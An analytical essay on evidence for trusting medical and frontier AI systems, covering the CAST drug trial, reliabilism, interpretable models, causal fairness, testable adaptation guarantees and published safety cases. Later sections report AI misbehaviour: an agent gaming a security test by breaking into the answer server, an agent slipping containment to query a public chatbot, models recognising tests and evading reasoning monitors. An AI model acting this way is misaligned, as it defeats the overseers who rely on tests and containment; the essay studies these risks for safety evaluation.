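London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers know most of what determines whether a bridge will stand, so their explanations are a good reason to trust it. Medical theories are far less complete. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the final stage of trials fail there.

A convincing theory can also do harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

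London would have regulators approve an AI system for specific uses, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test the system on data from varied settings, then compare it with standard care in a trial that measures outcomes that matter to patients. They would keep checking its accuracy as medical practice changed.

None of this shows that correlations are enough to guide treatment. A randomised trial of lithium shows that taking it improves patients' moods, which is causal knowledge, but doesn't reveal the mechanism. London's examples therefore support relying on a known effect without knowing how it comes about. He would let a hospital use the pneumonia network to find patients who are likely to die under standard care, but he says that how to help them is a separate, causal question.

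### The drugs that suppressed the wrong thing

Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack, and people who have them are more likely to die suddenly. Because the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats, many doctors expected them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. They first tried drugs on each patient. In 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, a drug suppressed the extra beats, as the theory required, and the investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo.

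After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

In the doctors' causal model, the drugs reduced extra heartbeats, which in turn reduced deaths. The model lacked some other path by which the drugs killed people. A trial measures the combined effect of every path, including those nobody has thought of, but reasoning from a mechanism includes only the paths in the model. An AI system that reasoned flawlessly from the doctors' model would have recommended the drugs. In 1991 the investigators still didn't know how the drugs caused the extra deaths, but they didn't need to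 in order to advise against using the drugs.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses CAST to argue that trials are better evidence than mechanisms. Bennett Holman, another philosopher, objects that the theory was never as well accepted as this suggests. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) recounts Holman's version. Even Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the theory, thought that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. The US drug regulator and the manufacturers then organised a conference on what evidence the drugs would need for approval. Its leader had financial support from drug companies and, on Holman's account, prevented critical discussion. The conference decided that showing a drug suppressed extra beats was sufficient, and the regulator accepted this.

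If Holman is right, CAST discredits a weak argument that companies had promoted, not evidence about mechanisms in general. This correction is fair, but it still took a trial to expose the mistake.

### Evidence of both kinds

Russo and Williamson (2007), in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, argue that causal claims in medicine need both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect, usually a correlation, and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. A correlation alone might be due to chance, a hidden common cause or a badly run study.

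CAST is consistent with this thesis. Before the trial, nobody had shown that patients who took the drugs died less often, so by Russo and Williamson's standard the benefit had not been established.

Lithium looks like a harder case, but that depends on how much evidence of a mechanism the thesis demands. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), in *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?*, defend a version in which researchers must establish that a suitable mechanism exists. A good randomised trial can help establish this, because it makes a hidden common cause less likely. Lithium could therefore pass this version, though it would fail one that required doctors to know the mechanism in detail. Illari (2011), in *Mechanistic evidence*, finds the thesis ambiguous in several ways and concludes that some weaker readings are true.

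On a weak reading, the thesis differs little from London's view when there are large, well-run trials, but more when trials are impossible. Nobody can randomly expose people to a suspected carcinogen, so the International Agency for Research on Cancer has experts weigh studies of people, experiments on animals and studies of mechanisms. Jones and colleagues argue that these kinds of evidence tend to have different biases, so each can expose errors in the others.

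Mechanisms also matter when doctors want to apply a trial's result to different patients. *Causal Evidence and Dispositions in Medicine and Public Health* describes a growing movement, associated with the work of Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright, to combine trials with other causal evidence. CAST shows why this other evidence is needed. The *Preliminary report* stated that nobody knew whether the trial's results applied to other patients, but doctors have since avoided flecainide in many kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study.

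Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues argue in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) that this went too far. Only about a fifth of CAST's patients had hearts that pumped normally, and more than a third had received no treatment to restore blood flow. Flecainide slows the heart's electrical signal, and in tissue short of blood, a slowed signal can circle back and trigger a dangerous rhythm. If this killed CAST's patients, people with good blood flow may be at less risk.

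The newer evidence is mixed. In one study of patients with stable coronary disease, 9% of those on flecainide died within three years, compared with 19% of similar patients on another class of drug. But the patients were not randomised, and doctors may have given flecainide to healthier people. Another study found worse outcomes with flecainide's class of drugs when patients had obstructed arteries. Karakasis and colleagues want new prospective studies before anyone changes practice. Researchers can use the proposed mechanism to decide which patients to study next, but not as a substitute for studying them.

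The philosopher Daniel Steel calls a related difficulty the "extrapolator's circle". To apply a result to new patients, we need to know that the mechanism works the same way in them, and finding that out may require the study we hoped to avoid. Someone who leaves a variable unmarked in a selection diagram faces the same difficulty.

### Reliability without an explanation

A hospital that buys an AI system has a second mechanism to think about, which is how the software reaches its answers. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can have good reason to believe the software's results without knowing this. Their view is called computational reliabilism. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results. The signs of a reliable process are that:

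- developers have checked the software and compared its results with reality;
- its results stay stable when inputs or assumptions vary;
- similar methods have a good record;
- experts in the field have guided its design and use.

They also doubt that transparency can provide the justification instead. If people need a second program to explain the first, they also need a reason to trust the second, and so on.

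In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of this but argue that someone can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a program correctly tells a doctor that an operation gives a patient the best chance of survival. The patient may care more about avoiding a long stay in hospital, and the doctor can't weigh that without knowing what the recommendation assumed. Durán and Jongsma largely agree that reliability isn't enough for action, and in their *Response to our reviewers* they discuss it as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

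Reliabilism has an older difficulty called the generality problem. Any result comes from a process that we can describe in many ways, and the process may be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. Suppose the model that detected collapsed lungs partly by looking for chest tubes finds 95% of cases with a tube and 60% of cases without one, and four-fifths of the test cases have tubes. It then finds 88% of the test cases overall, but the relevant figure for an untreated patient, who has no tube, is 60%. Someone has to know that tubes matter to calculate that figure, and they usually learn this by thinking about how the model works or how doctors treat patients.

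### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws the opposite lesson about software, arguing in a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people making high-stakes decisions should stop trying to explain black boxes and instead use models that people can understand. An explanation that matches a black box in 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and one that matched in every case could replace the black box.

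Rudin also disputes that readable models must be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin and her colleagues found a simple rule that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

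This is a strong argument against secret formulas that do no better than a short rule. But the short rule still relies on correlation. It predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. Binkyte and colleagues suggest that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could distort predictions from such data. Someone who can read the rule can more easily ask whether its predictions are distorted in this way, but can't tell from the rule alone.

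London worries that people who can read a model will be tempted to treat its correlations as causes. He also calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths. Some philosophers have used the same phrase to criticize his position. Patients' health depends on what doctors do with a prediction, so a slightly less accurate model that doctors can question may lead to better treatment. Trials could compare patients' outcomes under the two kinds of model. Rudin's case is also weaker for language models, since nobody has shown that a fully readable model can do the same work.

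### When several aims conflict

Binkyte and colleagues (2026) require causal knowledge for a different reason. They describe each aim of trustworthy AI as a requirement that a system's behaviour stay the same under some change. A fair system shouldn't change its decision when a person's race or sex changes. A private one should give nearly the same results whether or not a particular person's record was in the training data. A robust one should work equally well in different places. An explainable one should respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. A system that must also be accurate has to respond to some changes, and the aims can conflict over which ones.

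The researchers give the example of a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Age affects patients' laboratory results, which affect their risk, and the researchers consider this a legitimate reason for predictions to differ. Age also affects insurance type, which they consider an unfair reason. A method that removes every statistical link with age loses the laboratory information along with the insurance information. With a causal graph, a developer can remove only the effect of age through insurance type.

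In a simulation of this example, a general fairness constraint made the model noticeably less accurate. Adding noise to every input to protect privacy also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer patients' insurance from their other data. The method that used the full causal graph scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability. A method with only partial causal knowledge came second overall, but did better than the full-graph method in a new hospital.

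The simulation is weak evidence, as the researchers partly acknowledge by calling it a stylised proof of concept. They generated all the data from one causal model and used the same model to define several of the scores. For instance, they measured explainability as the share of variation in predictions that came from causally justified inputs. A method that uses the causal graph to discard the other inputs is bound to score well.

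They also slightly overstate the case that causal knowledge is necessary. They concede that statistical methods may be enough for a single aim under limited changes, but not once there are more aims or a requirement for accuracy. But a model that gives every patient the same score needs no causal knowledge to be fair in their sense, private and unaffected by a move to a new hospital, though it is useless. Causal knowledge becomes important when a developer wants to meet several aims while losing as little accuracy as possible.

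The developer can supply the knowledge, as in the simulation, so the argument doesn't require the AI system to reason about causes. The graph also can't show that insurance type is an unfair basis for a prediction. Binkyte and colleagues accept that some disputes about fairness are disputes about values, and that a causal model only clarifies what people disagree about.

### Competence and purpose

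Values matter even more when a system chooses actions. A causal model predicts what each action would do, but something else has to determine which results the system prefers. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 6% of asthmatics with pneumonia die in intensive care, which costs \$20,000, and 30% die at home, where care costs \$500. A hospital's system knows these figures exactly and treats each death as equivalent to a cost of *v* dollars. It chooses intensive care if

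$$(0.30-0.06)\,v>20{,}000-500$$

which means that *v* must be above \$81,250. If *v* is \$50,000, the system sends the patient home. If *v* is a million dollars, it keeps her in hospital. Its causal model is equally accurate in both cases.

A good record on these patients wouldn't reveal the system's purpose either. A system with *v* set to \$100,000 would send every asthmatic to intensive care, just like one with *v* set to \$1 million. But the two would make different decisions about a \$50,000 treatment that lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points. The first would value that benefit at \$10,000 and withhold the treatment, while the second would value it at \$100,000 and provide it.

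More causal knowledge can make a system with the wrong purpose more dangerous, because it can help the system achieve that purpose. For example, a developer might reward an AI agent only for its score on a security test, when the surest way to a high score is to break into the computer that holds the answers. Better causal knowledge would not by itself prevent the break-in, and it might help the agent succeed.

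### What a proof would have to include

Suppose somebody proves that a system's causal model is accurate. In any situation *s*, and for any action *a*, its estimate of the probability of harm is within η of the true probability:

$$\left|\hat P(\text{harm}\mid s,do(a))-P(\text{harm}\mid s,do(a))\right|\le\eta$$

This proof limits the system's errors but not its choices. A statement about its choices has to include π, the rule by which it picks an action:

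$$P(\text{harm}\mid s,do(\pi(s)))\le\varepsilon$$

One way to get from the first statement to the second is to add a gate that blocks any action whose estimated probability of harm is above ε − η. If the limit (ε) is 1% and the estimates are accurate to within 0.4 percentage points (η), the gate blocks anything above 0.6%. The true probability of harm from any permitted action is then at most 1%, whatever the system is trying to achieve. This requires that some action is always permitted, such as handing the decision to a doctor, and that people have specified "harm" correctly.

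The gate also has to cover everything the system can do. If the system can alter the gate, the patient records or the instructions staff receive, the causal model must include those actions and their effects. A model of pneumonia alone would rate a change to the records as harmless, because the model includes no causal path from the records to the patient.

Causal graphs can also help check what a reward encourages. In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that a system could gain by controlling a variable only if the graph has a path from the system's decision, through that variable, to its reward. Suppose a hospital rewards a system for reducing deaths on its wards. One path runs from the system's discharge decision, through where the patient dies, to the reward. The system could therefore improve its score by sending dying patients home. Rewarding survival for 30 days, wherever the patient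 is, would remove that incentive.

The condition assumes that the system pursues the reward in the graph. Training may produce a system that pursues something that was only correlated with that reward in the training data. For example, it might have learned to keep patients away from the wards, because fewer patients there meant fewer deaths. Ruling this out with a proof would require either analysing the trained system or restricting its actions so tightly that its goals don't matter.

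## What evidence would show provably correct adaptation?

Suppose a company sells a pneumonia triage tool that reads a patient's record and a description of the hospital's services, then recommends sending the patient home or asking a doctor. The tool did well at the hospital where the company developed it, and a second hospital is thinking of buying it. The company promises that the tool "provably adapts" to new hospitals. Nobody can test that promise yet, because the company hasn't specified which changes the tool can handle or what counts as handling them.

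### A claim that someone could test

The company would have to spell out five things:

1. **The changes covered.** Each kind of patient may be up to twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, or as little as half as common. Up to two laboratory results per patient may be missing.
2. **The specification.** The tool sends home at least a fifth of pneumonia patients, and no more than 1% of those die within 30 days.
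3. **The assumptions.** Patients with the same record face the same risk at home in both hospitals. Both hospitals' records use the same units and codes. The old hospital measured the risk at home correctly, in a randomised trial.
4. **The guarantee.** If the assumptions hold, the tool meets the specification with a probability of at least 99%.
5. **The response to other changes.** If the tool detects a change outside the list, it refers every patient to a doctor and alerts the staff.

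The claim means almost nothing if any of these is missing. Without a list of changes, the company could call every failure an exception. Without the minimum share in the specification, a tool that never sent anyone home would pass. If the company didn't state its assumptions, the hospital couldn't tell whether the proof applied to it. A guarantee without a probability might hold only 51% of the time. Without the last item, nobody would know what the tool would do when a new strain of pneumonia arrived.

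Richens and Everitt point out that some changes aren't naturally described as interventions, such as a new variable in the environment or a change in which cases get into the data. These changes are easy to leave off the list. For example, a proof about interventions may not cover the second hospital if it sees only patients referred by family doctors.

The specification must also be testable with evidence. A trial generally can't establish that no patient who died after being sent home would have survived in hospital, because that is a counterfactual claim about individual patients. A death rate can be measured, even if it sounds like a worse standard.

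### Evidence for each part

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Outsiders choose changes from the list and keep them secret until the test | The tool misses its specification under a covered change, more often than the guarantee allows |
| Specification | Doctors look for harmful behaviour that would satisfy it | They find some |
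| Assumptions | A separate test of each | Patients with the same record die at home at different rates in the two hospitals |
| Guarantee | Independent software checks the proof, and the hospital confirms that it runs the program in the proof | The checker rejects a step, or the programs differ |
| Response to other changes | Outsiders introduce changes that aren't on the list | The tool keeps sending patients home |

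The hospital can confirm that it has the right program by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the code. This doesn't work if the company keeps the tool on its own servers. For those cases, Shakhovska and colleagues suggest alternatives like audits at the company, or attested inference, in which secure hardware certifies which program produced an answer.

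A matching fingerprint doesn't guarantee that the program receives the inputs the proof describes. Suppose the old hospital recorded blood oxygen pressure in kilopascals and the new one uses millimetres of mercury. A reading of 45 in the new units is dangerously low, but the tool would treat it as excellent.

Outsiders should choose the changes used to test the tool, because a company that knows them in advance can tune the tool to pass, perhaps without meaning to. The outsiders could publish a digital fingerprint of their list before the test, so they can later prove they didn't alter it. If the company fixes a failure, the outsiders need a new list to retest the tool.

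Even a perfect score can't establish that the tool copes with every covered change, so the outsiders must rely on the proof for changes they haven't tested. If the tool passes under 300 changes drawn at random, they can be 95% confident that it would fail under at most about 1% of changes drawn in the same way. The worst change might be in that 1%, so they should also search for changes likely to make the tool fail.

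The outsiders can also infer a causal model from the tool's choices, much as Richens and Everitt recover one from an agent's bets, and compare it with the true model. Suppose the company lets them alter the acceptable risk, which is normally 1%. They lower it until the tool stops sending a certain kind of patient home. If that happens at 0.8%, the tool is behaving as if such a patient's risk at home were 0.8%. They then remove home nurses from the description of the hospital's services and repeat the test. If the tool still switches at 0.8%, home nursing has no effect on survival in its implied model.

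They should do this for each kind of patient, because an average can hide serious errors. Nayebi gives a bound on the average error of probabilities recovered from an agent's choices in a fully observed environment. With an average regret of 1% and bets that each cover 10,000 attempts, the bound is about 0.03. An average error of 0.03 over 100 kinds of patient could mean an error of 0.3 for ten of them and no error for the rest.

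The outsiders might also test the tool on 59 changes that aren't on the list. If it detects all of them, they can be 95% confident that it would detect at least 95% of similar changes. They also need to count false alarms, because a hospital couldn't use a tool that raised one every week.

A monitor that checks only patients' records can still help. In one test, Shakhovska and colleagues cut errors by 28% by having a system decline to answer when its inputs looked too unfamiliar. But this kind of monitor will miss a change that leaves the records looking the same, such as the unrecorded medicine that interfered with a treatment in the transport example. The hospital can discover that kind of change only by following up with its patients.

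### How many trials are enough?

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so

$$\text{no failures in } n \text{ trials}\;\Rightarrow\; p\lesssim \frac{3}{n}\quad\text{with 95\% confidence}$$

Three hundred patients without a death would therefore support a limit of 1% on the death rate. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would require 30,000 patients. If the hospital sends home 20 patients a week, reaching that number would take about 29 years, and treatment would change long before then. Replaying the records of 300 patients 100 times doesn't help, because the repeats aren't independent. Simulated patients are quicker to produce, but the result then applies only to the simulator.

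Some patients will die however good the tool is. With 1,000 patients, the hospital can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1% only if four or fewer die. Even a tool with a true death rate of 0.5% would fail this test more than half the time. With 3,000 patients, the limit is 20 deaths, and the same tool would pass about 92% of the time.

If each of the company's three assumptions has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5% + 5% + 5% = 15%, whether or not they are related. All three therefore hold with a probability of at least 85%. Subtracting another 1% for the chance that the guarantee itself fails leaves at least 84%.

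Checking the assumptions matters most when the guarantee looks very strong. Suppose a proof shows that at most 1 in 10,000 patients sent home will die, but there is a 15% chance that one of its assumptions is false, in which case 5% will die. The expected death rate could then be as high as about 76 in 10,000. A proof of no deaths would reduce this only to 75, so the company would do better to spend its time checking the assumptions.

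### A verdict on the triage tool

In an invented example, the proof checker accepts the company's proof and the fingerprints match. Nurses compare 300 records with the original charts and find no differences in units or codes. The tool meets its specification under 300 secret changes to the mix of patients, simulated from the old hospital's data. It also detects 59 changes outside the list, all of which alter the patients' records.

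The outsiders then find that the tool behaves as if patients with chronic lung disease had a 0.8% risk of dying at home, whether or not nurses visit them. Nurses visited these patients every day at the old hospital, but the new hospital has no home nurses. In recent years, its doctors have sent 50 such patients home, and six died. If the true risk were 0.8%, six or more deaths would happen about three times in a million. The doctors had probably chosen the healthier patients, so the risk for the others is probably even higher.

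So patients with the same record at the two hospitals face different risks at home, and the claim is false for the new hospital. The proof is still valid, but one of its premises is false. The tool repeats the asthma mistake despite having a machine-checked proof and a perfect score on 359 tests. The simulations didn't reveal the problem because they changed only the mix of patients, and the monitor didn't detect it because the records looked normal.

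If the tool would still send enough people home, the company could refer every patient with lung disease to a doctor and limit its claim to the other patients. Suppose the revised tool passes a new set of secret tests, and three of the next 1,000 patients it sends home die. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the death rate is below about 0.8%. That is a good reason to use the tool on patients without lung disease, as long as the hospital's arrangements for home care stay the same.

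Most of this confidence comes from the trial. The proof means the hospital needn't repeat the trial when its mix of patients changes within the stated limits. If the hospital changes its home care, the proof no longer helps and the tool needs another trial.

### How close do published safety cases come?

AI companies have begun to write safety cases, which have a similar aim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them.

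In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company argued that a model secretly pursuing its own aims could cause severe harm only if it understood its own situation and could hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. Tests on related tasks suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities, so the company concluded that the model couldn't cause severe harm in this way.

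*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review by six outsiders, who spent about four person-months on the safety case. They praised it as unusually explicit but found gaps in most of the five parts. The case has no exact specification because it doesn't define "severe harm". It applies to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It doesn't make clear whether "the model" includes tools and long-term memory. The reviewers asked how long the case would remain valid, because the company is trying to build some of the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. They also wanted a statement of what behaviour would invalidate it.

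They also challenged its main assumption with two accidents, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 an error in trading software cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike loss meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. A defender could reply that the safety case is about deliberate sabotage, which is harder to get past colleagues than an honest mistake. But the accidents show that a single bad change can get through ordinary checks and cause enormous damage.

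In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried writing a case from the side of a customer, an imagined robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. They designed tests of whether the person who approves the agent understands the safety argument well enough, but haven't yet tried them. They also found that the company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which developers don't currently provide. Without one, the company would have to assume that the model is safe or find its own evidence.

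In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be hard. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents do and alerts that can automatically pause a training run. The guidelines cover only frontier reinforcement learning runs, not deployment.

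These practices are sensible, and the automatic pause makes clear what happens when something goes wrong. But a list of practices doesn't establish how likely harm is. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That would provide more evidence, because attempts should be more common than successes.

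OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advanced to each new stage. OpenAI says it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it relies heavily on containment during research. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of containment.

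This containment policy is probably OpenAI's closest match to the five-part form. "The model never reaches the live internet" is an exact specification, and one escape would refute it. In September, an agent got through a gap in the company's earlier restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, which was the right response to a refuting result. However, failed escape attempts by today's models are weaker evidence that the policy would contain more capable ones.

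In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside evaluators, as Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. A single clear counterexample could refute some of these claims. Another evaluator, METR, will set its own priorities within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

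But the outsiders' access is limited. The engagements are short, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports. It can't do so simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things.

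### Models that recognise tests

All this behavioural evidence depends on the model acting in tests as it would in use. A language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 30,000 tests, only about 3,000 are informative, so the upper limit on its failure rate in use is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. Evaluators usually don't know what share of the tests the model recognises.

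Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In experiments from 2025, models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned that they were being evaluated, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models recognising the tests. In later work, models trained on invented documents about how evaluations are designed scored as safer without ever mentioning that they might be in a test. The absence of such a mention is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test.

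*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, distinguishes whether a model detects a test, whether it merely reacts to the format of the prompt, and whether either affects how safely it acts. A benchmark result can mislead unless the researchers specify which of these they measured.

The problem may be growing. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's own evaluations found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. OpenAI's September guidelines would have developers track test recognition and stop a model from proceeding if recognition passes a set threshold, but this works only if the measurement detects recognition that the model doesn't mention.

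A formal proof would apply whether or not an input looked like a test, but large language models are still too big to verify. Evaluators can instead make tests harder to recognise. If the triage tool used a language model, the outsiders could mix invented patients into the hospital's ordinary records, with staff ready to intercept the recommendations. The outsiders could then train a separate program to tell the invented records from the real ones. If that program did much better than guessing, the triage tool might be able to tell them apart too, and the outsiders would need to write more realistic records before counting any results.
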